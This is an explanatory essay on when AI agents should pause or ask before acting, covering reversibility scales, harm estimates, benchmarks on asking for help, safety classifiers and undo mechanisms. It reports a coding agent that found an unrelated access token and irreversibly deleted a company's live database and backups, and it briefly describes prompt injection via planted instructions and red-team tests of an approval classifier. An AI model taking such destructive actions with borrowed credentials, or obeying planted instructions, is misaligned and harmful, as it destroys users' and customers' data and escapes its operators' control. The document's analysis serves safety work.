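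Even when the assumption holds, the company needs to know why the inputs changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the world from faults in the system that collects the data. Blurred camera images, for example, might come from a foggy week or a dirty lens. The method reproduces each kind of change on older data with known outcomes to estimate how much worse the model does and how much performance a repair would recover. In tests on real data with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally made both estimates more accurate. A company running a fleet could use the results to decide whether to clean the cameras or make the cars more cautious in fog.

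## When AI agents should be cautious in unfamiliar situations

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or spending money. It often meets situations unlike its training, and most of them are harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed about a million tool calls by agents built on the company's models. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Asking before every unfamiliar step would waste a lot of the user's time, but an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would interrupt about once in 125 actions.

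### One task with three surprises

Suppose a bicycle-rental company asks an agent to convert a supplier's parts list, order 20 helmets, and clear out a test copy of its booking database. The parts list is in a file format the agent has never encountered, and helmets cost $46 instead of the expected $40. The "test" database contains a booking made two minutes ago, so it may be the *production* database, the live one the business runs on.

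The probabilities and amounts here are invented:

| Surprise | Can a mistake be undone? | Reach | Who bears the harm | Expected harm of carrying on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown file format | Yes, by converting the file again | One file | The company | 30% × $1 = $0.30 |
| Changed price | Mostly, by returning the helmets for a $30 fee | One order | The company | 10% × $30 = $3 |
| Possible production database | Only from a separate backup | Every booking | Customers, who had no say | 20% × $50,000 = $10,000 |

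If asking costs $2 worth of somebody's time and prevents the harm, then by the threshold formula used for cars, the agent should convert the file without asking but ask about the helmets and the database. A novelty score would probably rate the file as the most novel and the database as the least, because a production database can look almost exactly like its test copy.

Reversibility matters because it limits the harm. If a permanent mistake would cost L, and undoing it costs u and works with probability v, the harm is

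H = u + (1 − v)L.

A separate backup that costs $200 to restore and works 95% of the time reduces the harm from deleting the bookings from $50,000 to $2,700. The expected harm falls to $540, so the agent should still ask. It could also check where the new booking came from before asking, since checking doesn't change anything.

### Judging what an agent can undo

In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. *POLAR* (2026) describes a shift toward treating reversibility as a matter of degree. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives each task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1. The ratio depends on the agent's tools, so a developer knows it before the task begins. A task with a high ratio can still be unsafe if its one irreversible step is deleting bookings.

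Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rate individual actions on a five-level scale, from R0 for actions that only read to R4 for those that include telling outsiders something. They count an action as exactly reversible only if

- someone has a full record of the earlier state,
- the agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and
- nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it.

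A public message fails the last test even if its author deletes it, because people may have read it.

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 agent tools, putting 62% at R0, 21% at R4, and few in between. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help and agreed with only 75, rating 67 tools higher and six lower. The sample deliberately included many of the in-between tools, so the agreement rate isn't an estimate of overall accuracy. But the disagreements show how much a rating depends on assumptions, such as whether an outsider might notice the change.

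They also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when a gate based on the scale would have required approval. In 29 runs, they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. A simple rule requiring approval for anything that changes data would have caught 18 of these actions, while the gate would have caught all 29. The gate would have caught the other 11 because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read data. In 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule, but both would have interrupted the work about 1.6 times per run.

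### An agent deletes a live database

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. Crane, the founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the staging (testing) environment when it found that some login credentials didn't match.

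To fix this, the agent decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the live data was gone, along with the backups that PocketOS could see. The next morning, people arrived to pick up cars from rental businesses that had no record of these customers. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the businesses rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

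When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's after-the-fact explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behavior. The agent also cited a rule in its instructions against destructive commands, but that rule was about git, a tool for tracking changes to code. A list of forbidden commands can omit another command that does the same harm.

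The original mismatch was harmless, as was the rounding error that led Pony.ai's car to shut down its driving software, and in both cases the response caused the damage. The agent could have left the mismatch alone, asked about it, or checked what was on the volume.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported that Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that Railway later recovered all the data. He also disputes Crane's claim that every token has full access. He says narrower tokens existed, but the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick.

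Most importantly, both accounts agree that the command took effect immediately. Users already had 48 hours to cancel deletions made through Railway's website. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same window for deletion commands sent by software. With that window in place, the agent's guess would probably have caused only a short outage.

### Why trial and error fails when harm is permanent

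An agent can safely learn by trying everything only if it can recover from its mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 actions and 1,000 in its first million. Its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, which is a success by the criteria of standard learning theory. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of doing permanent harm, the chance that the agent has avoided such harm is 37% after 10,000 actions and 0.004% after a million. The apple-tasting guarantee allows the number of mistakes to grow at about this rate, which is acceptable when mistakes are as harmless as tasting a bad apple.

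Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore give the agent a mentor. At each step t, the agent sees a situation x_t and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Let μ_t(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of these terms, so they measure the agent's shortfall, or *regret*, as

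R_T = Π_t μ_t(x_t, m(x_t)) − Π_t μ_t(x_t, a_t),

where m(x) is what the mentor would do and a_t is what the agent does. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

To learn from one situation about another, the agent needs an assumption that they call *local generalization*:

|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation x′ adds a risk of at most L times the distance between x′ and the current situation.

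Even with this assumption, the problem is unsolvable in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of situations, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and chooses the right action in each one separately, so the agent learns nothing about one region from an answer in another. An agent that seldom asks therefore has to guess in most regions.

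The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's behavior belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and occasionally asks the mentor for help at random, which it uses to update the weights. Before taking an action, it also asks for help whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, expected regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation.

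Both go to zero, but very slowly if n, the number of features, is large. Ignoring constants, after a million steps the bound allows the agent to ask on 10% of steps with one feature and on 72% with ten. An actual agent might ask less often, but the bound doesn't yet guarantee that it could work independently in practice.

The algorithm uses novelty as its trigger, which makes sense under local generalization because distance limits how bad a mistake can be. But in software, a small difference can matter enormously. If the addresses of a test database and a live one differ by a single word, and the agent's measure of distance treats them as nearly identical, L must be huge and the guarantee means little. The mentor must also be almost always safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

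### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that considers many possible models of the world, each with a probability. It takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β, and picks the policy with the best worst case among them:

π = argmax_π min_{ν ∈ M_β} V_ν(π).

Here M_β is the set of models it kept, and V_ν(π) is the expected future reward of policy π if model ν is true.

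Suppose the agent gives a 97% probability to a model in which deleting a volume affects only staging, and 3% to one in which it also destroys the live data. With β at 95%, the agent ignores the second model and deletes the volume. With β at 99%, it considers both models and looks for an action with a tolerable outcome in either. If every option has a worst-case value of zero, it lets its mentor decide. It also tends to ask the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own cautious plan.

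The safety guarantee concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the first deletion of a live database. For each such event within a broad class, the agent's collection includes a doomsday model that matches the true world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterward. As long as E hasn't happened, no evidence can separate this model from the truth. If the agent initially gave it probability w_E, then

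P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w_E.

If w_E is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to leave out no more than one hundred-millionth of its total belief. In return, the designers only need a mentor who won't cause the catastrophe, and they don't have to describe it or even think of it themselves.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it asking the mentor falls to zero. They assume that the agent's collection of models includes the true model of the world. They give no limit on how long this takes, and the calculations are intractable except for very simple collections.

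Another drawback for an agent that mostly meets harmless surprises is that the guarantee covers every unprecedented event in the class, good or bad. If β is high enough, the agent would defer to its mentor on the first unknown file format as well as the first live database. Neither theory shows how to tell which unfamiliar events are worth asking the mentor about, so a developer would still need estimates of harm.

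### How well agents choose when to ask

Experiments confirm that choosing when to ask is difficult. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced YRC-Bench ("Yield and Request Control"), a benchmark of 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. A novice that has mastered one set of tasks faces a changed set. It can hand control to an expert at any step, but doing so incurs a penalty. The novice never practices with the expert beforehand.

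A comparison of 23 methods for deciding when an AI agent should hand over control to an expert found that none came first in more than three of 19 environments. Handing over at random, at a rate tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Scores based on the agent's own confidence clearly beat a novelty detector in 10, much as softmax confidence had beaten novelty scores at finding a classifier's errors. But the comparison included only one kind of novelty detector, and the experts were programs that carried the same penalty for each use. A strategy trained with access to the expert and the changed tasks did much better in 10 environments, so the simple methods could be improved a lot.

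Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, studied language-model agents on 300 programming and database tasks. Annotators hid or confused essential information, creating 1,131 *blockers*, between three and five per task. One database task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could ask a simulated human, which answered only if a question targeted a real blocker. These are the results for three of the four models, where passing means succeeding in at least one of three attempts:

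| Task and model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Blockers resolved | Questions that were relevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Programming, GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Programming, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
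| Programming, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The agents asked too few of the questions they needed to, leaving many blockers unresolved, and around half of the questions they did ask, sometimes nearly three quarters, were irrelevant. The drop in pass rates somewhat exaggerates how bad their judgment was, because an agent had to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each blocker, independent of the others, would resolve all four in a task only 14% of the time. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

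Most surprises appear once the work is under way, so asking all the questions at the start would not have worked. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the description of a database task and couldn't explore the data, the share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Training can help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for resolving blockers with few wasted questions, and it improved on both kinds of task, even when they trained it on only one.

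Telling a model to ask when unsure doesn't seem to be enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and separately rewards the model for asking only when a query is ambiguous.

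The user also has to be able to answer the agent's question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies this separately from which missing details matter most to a programming task. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) lets an agent ask three or ten questions before it writes a formal specification, but the answers come from a reference solution. A real customer may not know what should happen to a booking that spans two time zones, so such tests can overstate how useful asking is.

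### What deployed agents and their users do

In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. As users gain experience, they seem to switch from checking each step to watching for trouble.

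The agent asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These are the most common reasons it stopped:

| Reason | Share of stops |
| --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
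| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most stops were ordinary coordination, and about one in nine was a request for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary and that the agent may not stop at the right moments. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping.

Asking for approval also works badly if people stop reading the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of them refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People may be more careful with their own code than in a test, but the decline fits the old finding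 that operators stop trusting an alarm that is usually false.

*Auto mode* replaces most of these prompts with a classifier that blocks actions it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. That comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can work without interruption.

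An 89% catch rate doesn't measure needless refusals, which could still make up most of the blocks if dangerous commands are rare. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a block, but outsiders can't tell how many of those blocks were mistakes. A needless block may do less harm than a needless question, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed without involving anyone. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

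### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

Crash researchers can grade harm by injuries and impact speed, but there is no agreed severity scale for agents. Anthropic used two of its own in 2026. Its February study used a scale from 1 to 10, on which responding to fire emergencies and deploying bug fixes to live websites had the same average risk, 3.6. The August scale ran from 0 to 10, with 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a production database and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. These scales rank events but don't show whether a 10 is twice as bad as a 5 or a thousand times as bad, and an agent needs that ratio to calculate expected harm.

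The effects of an agent's mistake can also take much longer to appear. Waymo could learn a lot by simulating the few seconds after a takeover, but a thief may use a leaked password months later, and an accountant may not find a wrong entry until the end of the year. Even in the PocketOS case, where the damage was obvious within minutes, Crane expected to spend weeks matching payment records to missing accounts. If developers labeled each event by what happened in the next hour, a ranker would learn to rate password leaks as harmless.

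Records of people stepping in are also less useful for AI agents than for self-driving cars. Most of the public record for cars comes from trained drivers whose job was to prevent accidents. When people interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason was to supply missing context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the category doesn't separate them from the rest. The logs are private, and there is no public equivalent of California's disengagement reports.

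Agents have one advantage here, because engineers can often copy a database and let the agent carry on with the copy, which they can't do with a street and everyone on it. Running the agent on the copy would show what would have happened there without the interruption, but not how a customer would have reacted to an email.

The text an agent reads can also contain malicious instructions, a trick known as *prompt injection*. The supplier's parts list, for example, might include a line telling the agent to email the customer database to some address. An attacker plants these instructions deliberately, as someone might leave boxes in the road, so a long record of harmless documents offers little protection. The agent also can't rely on a document's claim that an action is safe or reversible.

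Trajectory Labs, a testing company, tried 72 such attacks ten times each for Anthropic. None worked against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% of attempts worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic reviewer. Because repeated attempts at one attack are not independent, only the 72 different attacks should be counted. Zero successes in 72 is consistent with a success rate of up to about 4% for new attacks of the same kind. Attacks designed specifically against auto mode could succeed more often.

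### Dry runs, backups and undo

Because harm is hard to estimate well, developers can instead make mistakes easier to see and reverse. In a *dry run*, the agent shows what a command would change before running it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends dry runs, regular snapshots, and an action log with an undo button for each reversible action.

A dry run is useful only if a person or an automatic rule must check the preview before the agent acts. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, the programmer Alexey Grigorev explains how he learned this while using Claude Code to set up a website from a new laptop. The preview listed about 100 items to create when he expected five or six, because the record of what already existed was on his old computer. He had turned off permission checks, so the agent was already making the changes while he wondered about the number.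 Later, during the cleanup, he let it run a command that destroyed his live system, including what Fortune (2026) described as years of course data. A simple automatic rule, such as stopping when a plan touches more than twice the expected number of items, would have caught the first problem without anyone having to judge how much it mattered.

Grigorev's nightly backups disappeared with the database, because Amazon's hosting service deletes the two together. Amazon had kept a hidden copy, which took 24 hours to restore. He now exports a separate copy every night. A backup lowers the harm in the formula above only if the action that destroys the original can't also destroy the backup.

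Undoing an action can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to reverse an agent's edit to a text file after someone else had made further changes. Restoring a saved copy removed the agent's edit but erased the other person's work. Restoring the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit preserved that work, but left the agent's edit in place. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later work when the two were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping changes for a person to resolve. Restoring last night's backup of the rental company's database would similarly erase every booking made this morning.

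When restoration is impossible, an agent can try to compensate. *POLAR* describes a system called SagaLLM that prepares a compensating action for each step before the work begins, then runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. A refund can make up for a wrong charge, but the best remedy for a mistaken email may be a follow-up correction, which can't take back what the recipient has already read.

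A delay can make some irreversible actions reversible. If an agent's emails are held for ten minutes, a user can cancel a bad one, and Railway's 48-hour window lets a user cancel a deletion. The delay must be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the mistake. Forty-eight hours is plenty for a database that customers use every morning, but too short for an archive that nobody opens until the annual audit.
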